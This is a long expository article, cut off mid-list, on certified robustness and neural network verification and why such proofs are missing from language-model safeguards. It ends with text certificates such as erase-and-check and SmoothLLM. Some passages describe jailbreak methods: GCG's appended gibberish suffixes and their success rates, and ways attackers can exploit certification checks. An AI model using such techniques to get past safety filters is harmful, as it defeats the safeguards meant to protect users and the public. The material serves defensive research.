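# Why certified robustness and neural network verification are absent from deployed language model safeguards

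## What a robustness certificate is and what a language model safeguard is

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning research that produces mathematical proofs about how a neural network responds when someone alters its input. Many of these proofs come from neural network verification, which computes from a network's weights whether a given property holds for every input in a set. Others are statistical and hold with a stated probability. Researchers call both kinds certificates.

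Language models have a problem that looks much like the one these proofs address. People keep finding prompts that get a model to produce material its developer meant to block. Developers' published accounts of their countermeasures describe training the model to refuse, filtering, monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weak points, but hardly mention certificates. Developers do not publish everything, so they may use certificates without saying so publicly.

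### Adversarial examples and the defences that failed

The research grew out of a finding about image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a correctly classified picture x and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network assign x + r to a wrong class of their choosing. An exact search is too hard for a neural network, so they used an approximate optimiser. For every network and every picture they tried, it found an altered copy that the network misclassified but a person could hardly tell from the original. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every altered copy an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

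They called these inputs adversarial examples. The term now covers any input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output.

Random noise did far less damage than changes chosen to fool the network. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that they were barely readable, a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Its accuracy was zero on digits with a much smaller but deliberately chosen change. Ordinary testing is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in a billion. Many adversarial examples also fooled networks with different settings or networks trained on separate data, so an attacker can prepare an attack on one model and use it on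 another.

Researchers soon proposed defences, but most did not last. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reported that, a year after the discovery, no model had yet resisted such changes while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on ordinary inputs. A later defence, defensive distillation, trained a second network on the confidence scores of a first network instead of on yes-or-no labels. This cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced three new attacks that succeeded against it 100% of the time.

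Often the defence had blocked the attacker's method without fixing the network's weakness. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the network's error fastest. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year and found that seven worked by making the gradient useless. Some passed each image through a cleaning step with no usable gradient. Since a cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, the researchers ran the cleaning step as normal but computed the gradient as if the step changed nothing. With this and related techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one in part. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly, kept 47% accuracy under attack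 on a standard set of small colour photographs. The study excluded two further defences because they came with proofs.

By then the accepted test of a defence was the adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a persistent cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken.

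The cycle continues because an attacker needs only one attack to succeed, and a defender cannot prove that none will by collecting attacks that failed. A robustness proof rules out every successful attack within the set of inputs it covers, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

### Local robustness and the distance an attacker may move

A proof needs an exact claim, and the claim starts from a threat model: a statement of what the attacker may change, knows and wants. Certificates usually assume an attacker who knows everything about the network and wants a different output, but who may move the input only a limited distance. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, give the standard definition. A classifier F is ε-locally robust at an input x if

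F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′, and ε is the attacker's budget, the largest distance allowed. The inputs within distance ε of x form a norm ball around x. A certificate is a proof, either exact or holding with a stated probability, that the decision is the same for every input in the ball. The certified radius is the largest ε for which the proof holds.

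What counts as a small change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. Three are common:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. A limit of 2/255 lets an attacker shift every pixel of an image, but none by more than two of its 255 brightness steps.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. Shifting each of the 784 pixels of a small greyscale digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 distance of 2.8.
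- The ℓ0 norm is the number of coordinates that differ. Swapping two words in a film review gives a distance of 2, if each word is a coordinate.

These measures can give very different distances for the same change. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 in all three norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 784 in ℓ0. A certificate for a small ℓ∞ ball therefore does not cover the single flipped pixel, even if the change looks harmless. Carlini and Wagner declined to pick a best norm because they judged that none matches human perception perfectly.

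A verifier checks the definition by turning it into a minimisation problem. The network scores each class and outputs the one with the highest score. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), expresses the problem as finding the smallest margin, anywhere in the ball, between the scores of the correct class and any rival. If the smallest margin is above zero for every rival, no input in the ball changes the decision.

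Local robustness does not require F(x) to be correct. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that always returns the same answer. It has a certificate at every input but is useless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius.

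### What attacks measure and what proofs measure

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are bounds on the same unknown quantity, the share of test inputs for which the classifier is correct everywhere in the ball. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might break some of the inputs that survived. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because some inputs may be robust even though nobody has proved it.

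*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) measured both for networks trained in different ways on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the table, "adversarial" is the adversarial training described above, and "certified" is MTL-IBP, which trains a network to make proofs about it easier.

| Largest change per pixel | Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
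|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | certified | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| 8/255 | adversarial | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | certified | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

For the network with certified training at 2/255, attack and proof together place the true figure between 64.41% and 67.69%, a range of about three percentage points. For the adversarially trained network, the same two methods place it between roughly zero and 72.41%. The lower bound is roughly zero because the verifier certified none of the first ten images when Mao and colleagues gave it 1,000 seconds for each. The network may well be robust on most of the images that survived attack, but nobody can confirm this within that time limit.

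Two properties of a verifier, soundness and completeness, explain how this happens. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), another survey, defines a proof method as sound if every statement it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. A sound verifier never certifies a network that an attacker could fool within the ball. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never certifies anything is sound, but completeness takes a lot of computation. When a complete verifier outputs "not verified", an adversarial example exists in the ball. When an incomplete verifier does so, the network may be vulnerable, or the verifier may have underestimated the smallest margin.

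Li and colleagues describe a tradeoff between complete and incomplete verification. Complete verification is NP-complete, so in practice its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and a complete verifier may run out of time before it settles a case. Incomplete verification is faster but often too loose to prove anything useful about a network that wasn't trained to be verified.

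The survey also distinguishes deterministic certificates, which allow no error, from probabilistic ones, where the chance of wrongly certifying a vulnerable input stays below a chosen limit such as 0.1%. Randomized smoothing gives probabilistic certificates. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and derives a certificate from how often the classifier returns each label.

### Training, evaluation and live use

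Mangal and colleagues separate three moments at which a developer could use certification, and the demands differ a good deal between them.

Certified training builds the proof method into the loss, the quantity that the network learns to minimise. It lowers an upper bound on the error across the whole ball, whereas adversarial training lowers the error on the worst input that an attack has found. The best current methods blend the two, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains. The blended loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, but the certificate is still valid because it comes from a sound verifier applied after training.

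In an evaluation before release, the developer runs a verifier over a fixed test set and reports certified accuracy. Speed is less important here but still matters. Mangal and colleagues cite verifiers that needed up to five minutes per input to settle about 80% of cases on a small network. Certified accuracy describes the model as a whole and is not a guarantee about the next input it receives. If inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's expected accuracy against any attacker with budget ε, subject to the test set's sampling error.

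After release, the system can try to compute a certificate for each query, and withhold the answer or pass the query to a person if it fails. Suppose an attacker changed an original input by at most ε to produce the input x that the system received. If a certificate shows that every input within ε of x gets the same label, then the original gets that label too, so the attack did not change the label.

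Mangal and colleagues conclude that an input which passes the check is not an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues dispute such claims, which assume that the attacker moved the input by no more than ε. The system cannot observe that distance. If it was more than ε, the received input may be far enough inside the wrong class to earn a certificate there. Even within ε, if the model misclassifies the original input, a certified input gets the same wrong label. Cullen and colleagues seem right on both points about deployed systems, where nobody knows the true label or enforces the limit on distance. Checking each query also gives attackers new options. They can make the service less useful by sending inputs that are bound to fail the check, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge, and if they can see the certificates, they can skip the certified regions when they search for adversarial examples.

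### The layers of a language model safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from misusing a deployed language model, and developers usually combine several. They train the model to decline harmful requests. They also add safety filters, which are separate classifiers that label a prompt or an answer as harmful or harmless and can block it. They monitor use across many conversations, because a pattern of misuse may not be visible in any single one. Account controls let them limit, suspend or verify users, or reserve the riskiest capabilities for vetted customers. Red-teaming tests how well these measures work.

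A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a request presented as fiction. Others closely resemble the altered pictures of 2013. Mangal and colleagues, for example, reproduce a case in which an automated search found a string of gibberish that got ChatGPT to comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it.

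The old cycle of attacks and defences seems to have started again with language models, and at greater speed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers on attacks against language models between 2023 and 2025, and more than 200 on defences. It also reports that most of the defences, including the widely used technique of training a model on human ratings of its answers, have no provable guarantee.

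At least one of the layers, the safety filter, seems suited to such a guarantee because it is a classifier. It is locally robust at a harmful prompt if it still labels the prompt harmful after any change of up to a given number of words. A developer could train the filter for this property, report its certified accuracy before release, or try to compute a certificate for each query, yet these layers include no such proofs.

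## How robustness is proved: bounds, search and random noise

To certify an input, a verifier has to show that the margin between the correct class and every other class stays above zero throughout the norm ball. The ball contains too many inputs to test one by one, so most verifiers work from the network's weights.

In most networks in this research, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum z through an activation function. This is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. If every neuron kept the same state for all inputs in the ball, the network would act there as a single linear formula, whose smallest value is easy to compute. Neurons that are on for some of these inputs and off for others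 make the smallest value harder to compute.

### Exact search on aircraft networks

A verifier could try every combination of neurons being on or off. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, each a linear problem, and before 2017 specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that usually needs to try far fewer combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to decide whether a set of linear constraints has a solution.

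Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input in the given set that breaks the property. It gives each neuron two variables, one for the sum before the ReLU and one for the value after it. It starts from values that violate some of the constraints and changes them to fix one violation at a time. Along the way, a neuron's two variables may disagree, for example with 0 before the ReLU and 0.5 after it. The algorithm splits the problem only after it has repaired the same neuron five times, creating one branch with that neuron on and another with it off. If it finds values that satisfy every constraint, they describe a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists, so the property is true.

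The search also narrows each variable's range as it goes, which leaves many neurons with only one possible state. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split on only about 10% of the neurons.

The test case was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give bad advice between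 the simulated points.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Two of them require that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks to which they applied, in about 11 hours in total. A property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits on 41 networks, and the search timed out on the other four. Reluplex also took 11 hours to find a counterexample showing that one network violated a property about its advice when the two aircraft are far apart in height. General-purpose tools did much worse. Reluplex solved each of eight simpler properties within 93 seconds, whereas the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three and reached its four-hour limit on each of the others.

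Reluplex is sound and complete in theory, but the program rounds its numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on the rounding error do not guarantee soundness. Speed was the bigger weakness, because each extra neuron can double the number of cases and image classifiers have far more than 300 neurons.

### Interval and linear bounds

It is faster to compute a lower bound, a number that the true minimum cannot fall below, than to find the exact minimum. The property holds if the lower bound is above zero, but a bound below zero is inconclusive because the true minimum could still be above zero.

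A network small enough to check by hand shows how much depends on the way the bound is computed. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

y = h2 − 2h1

Let y be the margin between the correct class and its rival. The margin is 0.5 at the input x1 = 1.0, x2 = 0.5. An attacker may change each input by up to 0.1, and the verifier must prove that y stays above 0.

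Interval bound propagation is the simplest method. It tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| x2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| h1 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 |
| h2 | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7 |
| y | 1.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.1 | 1.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.1 |

The lower bound on y is −0.1, so the proof fails. But no input produces that value, because h2 is 1.3 only when x1 is 0.9, and h1 is 0.7 only when x1 is 1.1. The intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x1.

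A verifier can keep that information by carrying formulas instead of numbers. Both neurons are on throughout the ball, so h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = x1 + x2. Substituting these gives

y = (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 − x2) = −x1 + 3x2.

The smallest value is −1.1 + 3 × 0.4 = +0.1, so the property holds. The two calculations certify different radii for the same network. For a budget ε, the interval bound is 0.5 − 6ε, which is positive for ε below about 0.083. The linear bound is 0.5 − 4ε, which is positive for ε below 0.125, the true limit for this input.

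The linear formula was exact because no neuron changed state, but in a larger ball a neuron can. If each input to the same network can move by up to 0.5 from x1 = 0.3, x2 = 0.8, then x1 − x2 ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the neuron h1 is off for some inputs and on for others.

CROWN, a method from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), encloses such a neuron between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph over the range, from 0 at a sum of −1.5 to 0.5 at a sum of 0.5. This gives

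h1 ≤ 0.25(x1 − x2) + 0.375.

Since y falls as h1 rises, putting the upper line in place of h1 gives a safe lower bound:

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − 2[0.25(x1 − x2) + 0.375] = 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.75.

Its smallest value, at x1 = −0.2 and x2 = 0.3, is −0.4. Interval bounds would give −0.9. The true minimum is +0.1, so the property holds, but neither method can prove it.

Replacing a curve or a kink with straight lines in this way is called linear relaxation. In a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the output, substituting lines layer by layer until only the inputs are left. It chooses the lines separately for each neuron and can also handle smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. For a network of l layers with w neurons each, Li and colleagues give a computation time on the order of lw² for intervals, lw³ for linear bounds and 2 to the power lw for exact search. But linear relaxation leaves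 a gap between the lines and the true function at every uncertain neuron, and later layers can magnify it.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound recovers the exactness by combining cheap bounds with splitting. In the example, the verifier splits on h1:

- If h1 is off, then y = x1 + x2, which is at least −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1.
- If h1 is on, then y = −x1 + 3x2, which is at least −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1.

One of these must be the case, so y is at least 0.1 and the property holds. In a larger network, the verifier picks an uncertain neuron, splits the problem in two and computes a bound for each part. It discards the parts whose bound is above zero and splits the rest again. It stops when no parts are left, when it finds a real counterexample or when time runs out. For networks with few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons.

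Reluplex makes the same kind of split, but it needs a run of simplex steps in each branch. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which graphics processors can do quickly for many branches at once. However, plain CROWN could not use the fact that a branch covers only part of the ball. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) solved this with a penalty term. In the branch where x1 − x2 is at least 0, the verifier subtracts β(x1 − x2) from y, for some β of zero or more. The result is never greater than y in that branch, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on y. The verifier then searches for the β that gives the highest bound. In the small example, β = 0 is already enough, but in deep networks the penalty can tighten the bound considerably. If the search has to stop early, the bounds computed so far are still valid.

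The best-known verifier of this type, α,β-CROWN, also tunes the lines. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 can serve as a lower bound on the ReLU, so the verifier adjusts α to raise the final bound. Poor choices of α and β make the bound looser but never wrong, so an optimiser can set them by trial and improvement.

Verifiers have become much faster on the aircraft networks, which are now a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The original runs had taken from seconds to days, and some never finished. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement, but splitting also seems to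 matter. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries an attack and then computes linear bounds without any splitting, proved only 54 of the 139, although unlike the three leaders it ran without a graphics processor.

### Certified training

Branch and bound still fails when too many neurons are uncertain. This is why Mao and colleagues could certify almost nothing for the adversarially trained photo classifier. The difficulty depends partly on how the weights are arranged. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen that supplies test cases to VNN-COMP, makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it to have more uncertain neurons. The rewritten network computes exactly the same function, so it is just as robust as the original.

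Some networks are easier to verify than others, and a developer can train for this. In the example, y = h2 − w·h1, where w is the weight on h1. At the first input, with a budget of 0.1, the interval lower bound is 1.3 − 0.7w. With w = 2 this is −0.1 and the proof fails. Certified training includes the bound in the loss, so each training step also pushes w in the direction that raises the bound. At w = 1.5 the bound is +0.25, and the method that needs the least computation now proves the property. But changing w also changes what the network computes for its other training examples, which it still has to classify correctly. The conflict between raising the bound and classifying these examples reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

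Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, were among the first to train networks this way. They considered the set of all values the network's last layer can produce when an attacker moves the input within the ball. That set has a complicated shape, so they enclosed it in a larger convex set, which has no dents or holes and is much easier to search. If the decision is the same throughout the larger set, no attack within the ball can change it.

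Later work found that looser bounds can train better networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used plain intervals, which are loose for a network trained without them. With a suitable loss and training schedule, the network adapted until the intervals became tight. This was enough because a bound used in training only has to be tight for the network that training produces. The method was fast and stable, and it beat more sophisticated ones in verified accuracy on three standard image datasets.

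An exact verifier can run out of time even on networks with certified training. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, the interval-based method whose results appear above, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 had no answer after 1,000 seconds. The share was 14% for one of the wider networks. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a major bottleneck, because better training has little practical value if nobody can prove the resulting guarantee in a reasonable time.

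### Randomized smoothing

All these methods analyze the network's weights, and by 2019 none had worked on ImageNet, a standard collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Randomized smoothing does not analyze the weights. It builds a new classifier g from any classifier f, and the certificate applies only to g. For an input x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give when random Gaussian noise is added to every value of x.

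Lecuyer and colleagues (2019) first proposed this as a provable defence, under the name PixelDP. They derived the guarantee from differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much a single record can influence a published result. Their certified radius was valid but smaller than it needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius that the votes alone can justify. Their procedure has four steps:

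1. Make 100 noisy copies of the input, run f on each, and take the most common label as the candidate A.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often f returns A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound pA on the true probability of A, using a method that goes wrong at most 0.1% of the time. Set pB = 1 − pA as an upper bound on the probability of any other label.
4. If pA is above one half, return A with its certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

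The radius, in ℓ2 distance, is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left.

Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. If an attacker shifts the input, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and f may return A less often. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all classifiers that return A for 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For a shift of 0.3, this worst classifier still returns A about 75% of the time. At 0.64 the share falls to 50% and A loses its majority. No f that meets the 90% condition does worse, so g keeps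 the label A for every shift shorter than 0.64. The formula cannot be improved without knowing more about f, because f could be this worst classifier, and g would then change its label just beyond the radius.

A radius of 0.64 is small for a photograph. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all of them, each moves by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, which is 0.42 of a grey level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attacker could instead change a single value by about 163 levels. The noise is far larger overall, with a standard deviation of about 128 levels on every value. An ordinary classifier is not trained on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on them.

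The formula does not include the number of pixels, so the same radius means a smaller change per pixel in a higher-resolution image. Cohen and colleagues argue that this need not make smoothing less effective, because higher-resolution images stay recognisable under stronger noise, which lets a developer raise σ and the radius with it. For a given image size, however, more noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture.

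The number of samples limits the radius too. A label with a true probability of 0.933 would win 100 votes out of 100 about once in a thousand tries. So at a 0.1% risk of error, even a unanimous vote of 100 copies supports no claim above pA = 0.933. In general, a unanimous vote of n copies gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)). For σ = 0.5 the largest possible radii are:

| Noisy copies | Highest pA | Largest certified radius |
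|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Each row takes ten times as much computation as the one before and adds less to the radius, even if f never makes a mistake. With 100,000 copies, a single ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds.

Classifying an image without certifying it takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote among so few copies is often too close to determine a winner. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than the true robust radius, which cannot alter the label but can bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier abstains most of the time.

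Smoothing demands less of a network than the other methods do, and its guarantee is of a weaker kind:

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | all the weights; ReLU or similar activations | a certain result for every case, given enough time |
| Interval and linear bounds | all the weights; a bounding rule for every operation in the network | certain when it succeeds, but it may fail on a robust input |
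| Branch and bound | as for linear bounds, plus time to split | certain; settles every case for ReLU networks if it can finish |
| Certified training | control over how the network learns | nothing until a verifier has checked the trained network |
| Randomized smoothing | only the ability to run the network, which must cope with noise | correct with a stated probability, for the smoothed classifier |

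The stated probability refers to the random draw of the noise. It does not mean that one attack in a thousand gets through, because a correct certificate covers every attack within the radius.

### What the VNN-COMP competition tests

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020, and most of its entrants use the weight-based methods. Each test, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or supplying a counterexample, earns nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Related instances form a benchmark, and the organisers scale the scores so that each benchmark counts equally. They run all the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost.

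The verification competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had 11 teams with 13 tools, and 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, leaving about 6% of the instances unsettled.

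Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points, and PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 1,814. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The shortage of people who can write a good verifier may therefore matter less than it did, although Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques.

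Many of the properties involve more than norm balls. One benchmark tests whether a network's prediction of the remaining life of an aircraft part falls within the expected range. Others concern the error of a database index, the limits of a power grid or the stability of a drone's controller. In each case someone has to write both the property and the set of inputs it covers as inequalities between numbers.

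The winner's 94% can't be used to estimate how often verification works in general, because the people who propose benchmarks choose networks and limits that current tools have some chance of handling, and some also remove instances that are too easy. Results vary widely between benchmarks. α,β-CROWN settled 80% of 200 instances from two networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. It settled 63% of 60 instances sampled from Kaulen's certified networks, 36 of which were chosen because they had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds or had timed out.

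The competition also tests whether the verifiers are themselves correct, since a program that uses a sound method can still have bugs. One benchmark turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks. Another hides counterexamples where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. Agate, a newcomer, had 955 after a late bug broke its counterexamples.

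Rounding also causes trouble. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the permitted set of inputs, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. The 2026 rules require counterexamples to satisfy the input limits exactly. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

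Two of the benchmarks are closer to language models. One uses vision transformers, which are image classifiers with the same basic architecture as a language model. The α,β-CROWN team cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one so that they could be verified. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 1/255, and the models correctly classify about 60% of unaltered images.

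The other benchmark, safeNLP, supplies almost a third of the instances in the main track. Its two tasks are recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and recognising certain medical queries. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the benchmark reduces to 30 values. A small network with 128 hidden neurons then sorts the embeddings into two classes. For each sentence in the class of interest, Marco Casadio and colleagues, who proposed the benchmark, generated variants with altered characters, altered words or new phrasing, and drew the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. The verifier must prove that the small network gives the same label to every point in the box.

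Casadio and colleagues suggest that such verified networks could screen the inputs of larger language systems, as a safety filter does. But the proof covers only the small network, not the much larger language model that turns sentences into embeddings, so a rephrasing whose embedding falls outside the box has no guarantee.

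## Certificates built for language models

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot change a token by a small amount, so certificates for text usually count changes instead of measuring their size. Attackers can replace, delete or add text, and each certificate covers only certain kinds of change.

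Early certificates of this kind were for small text classifiers, such as those that sort film reviews into positive and negative. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Robin Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace each word with any entry from a fixed list of similar words, and used interval bounds to cover all the combinations at once. Later methods applied randomized smoothing to the same problem. They classified many copies of a text, each with random words hidden or swapped for synonyms, and took the most common label.

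*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) explains why such threat models do not suit jailbreaks. Limiting the attacker to synonyms makes sense if the attacker wants the change to go unnoticed. But someone who wants a harmful answer from a language model does not need to hide the change, and can add a string of gibberish longer than the request itself. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for such strings, succeeded against GPT-3.5 in up to 84% of cases with 20 added tokens.

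### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues designed a procedure called erase-and-check, which adds a certificate to an ordinary safety filter. In the simplest version, the attacker may add up to d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. The procedure runs the filter on the whole input, then removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. If the filter labels any of these inputs harmful, the procedure labels the whole input harmful.

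To prove this, let P be a harmful prompt that the filter recognises, set d to 20, and suppose the attacker appends 12 tokens to P. One of the 21 versions is the input without its last 12 tokens, which is P itself. The filter labels P harmful, so the procedure labels the input harmful. The attacker's choice of tokens makes no difference, because the filter also checks the prompt without them.

A developer can therefore measure certified accuracy on harmful prompts without running an attack or analysing the filter's weights. If the filter recognises 92% of unaltered harmful prompts, erase-and-check recognises at least 92% of them after any attack of the permitted length. The remaining 8% have no guarantee, because the filter misses them even without an attack. If the filter's answers vary at random, the same argument applies to its probability of answering correctly.

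Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Llama 2, an open language model from Meta that they instructed to classify prompts, recognised 92% of the requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, recognised 100%. These figures are also the certified accuracies for every value of d. The harmful prompts used to train DistilBERT also came from AdvBench, so its perfect score may not carry over to other kinds of request.

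The guarantee applies only to harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues did not certify safe prompts because users have no reason to make a safe prompt look harmful. But a filter that labelled everything harmful would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so accuracy on safe prompts matters just as much. The procedure lowers that accuracy because each additional version it checks is another chance of a false alarm. With d at 20, erase-and-check still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, whose training had included shortened versions of safe prompts.

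The number of versions depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For an input of 100 tokens, including the added ones, the counts are:

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Most tokens added | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Anywhere, not necessarily together | 3 | 166,751 |

The last figure is the number of ways to remove none, one, two or three of 100 tokens (1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700). Kumar and colleagues also tested faster procedures that check only some of the versions. One, which checks a random 30%, still detected more than 90% of the prompts that GCG had altered. It has no certificate, because it may skip the one version that matches the original prompt.

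The certificate also requires the original request to remain intact somewhere in the input. If the attacker rewords the request, erasing parts of the input cannot recover the original, and the certificate does not apply.

### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from a weakness in the attacks. The suffixes that GCG finds are fragile. On Llama 2 and Vicuna, another open chat model, randomly changing about 10% of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM uses this in three steps:

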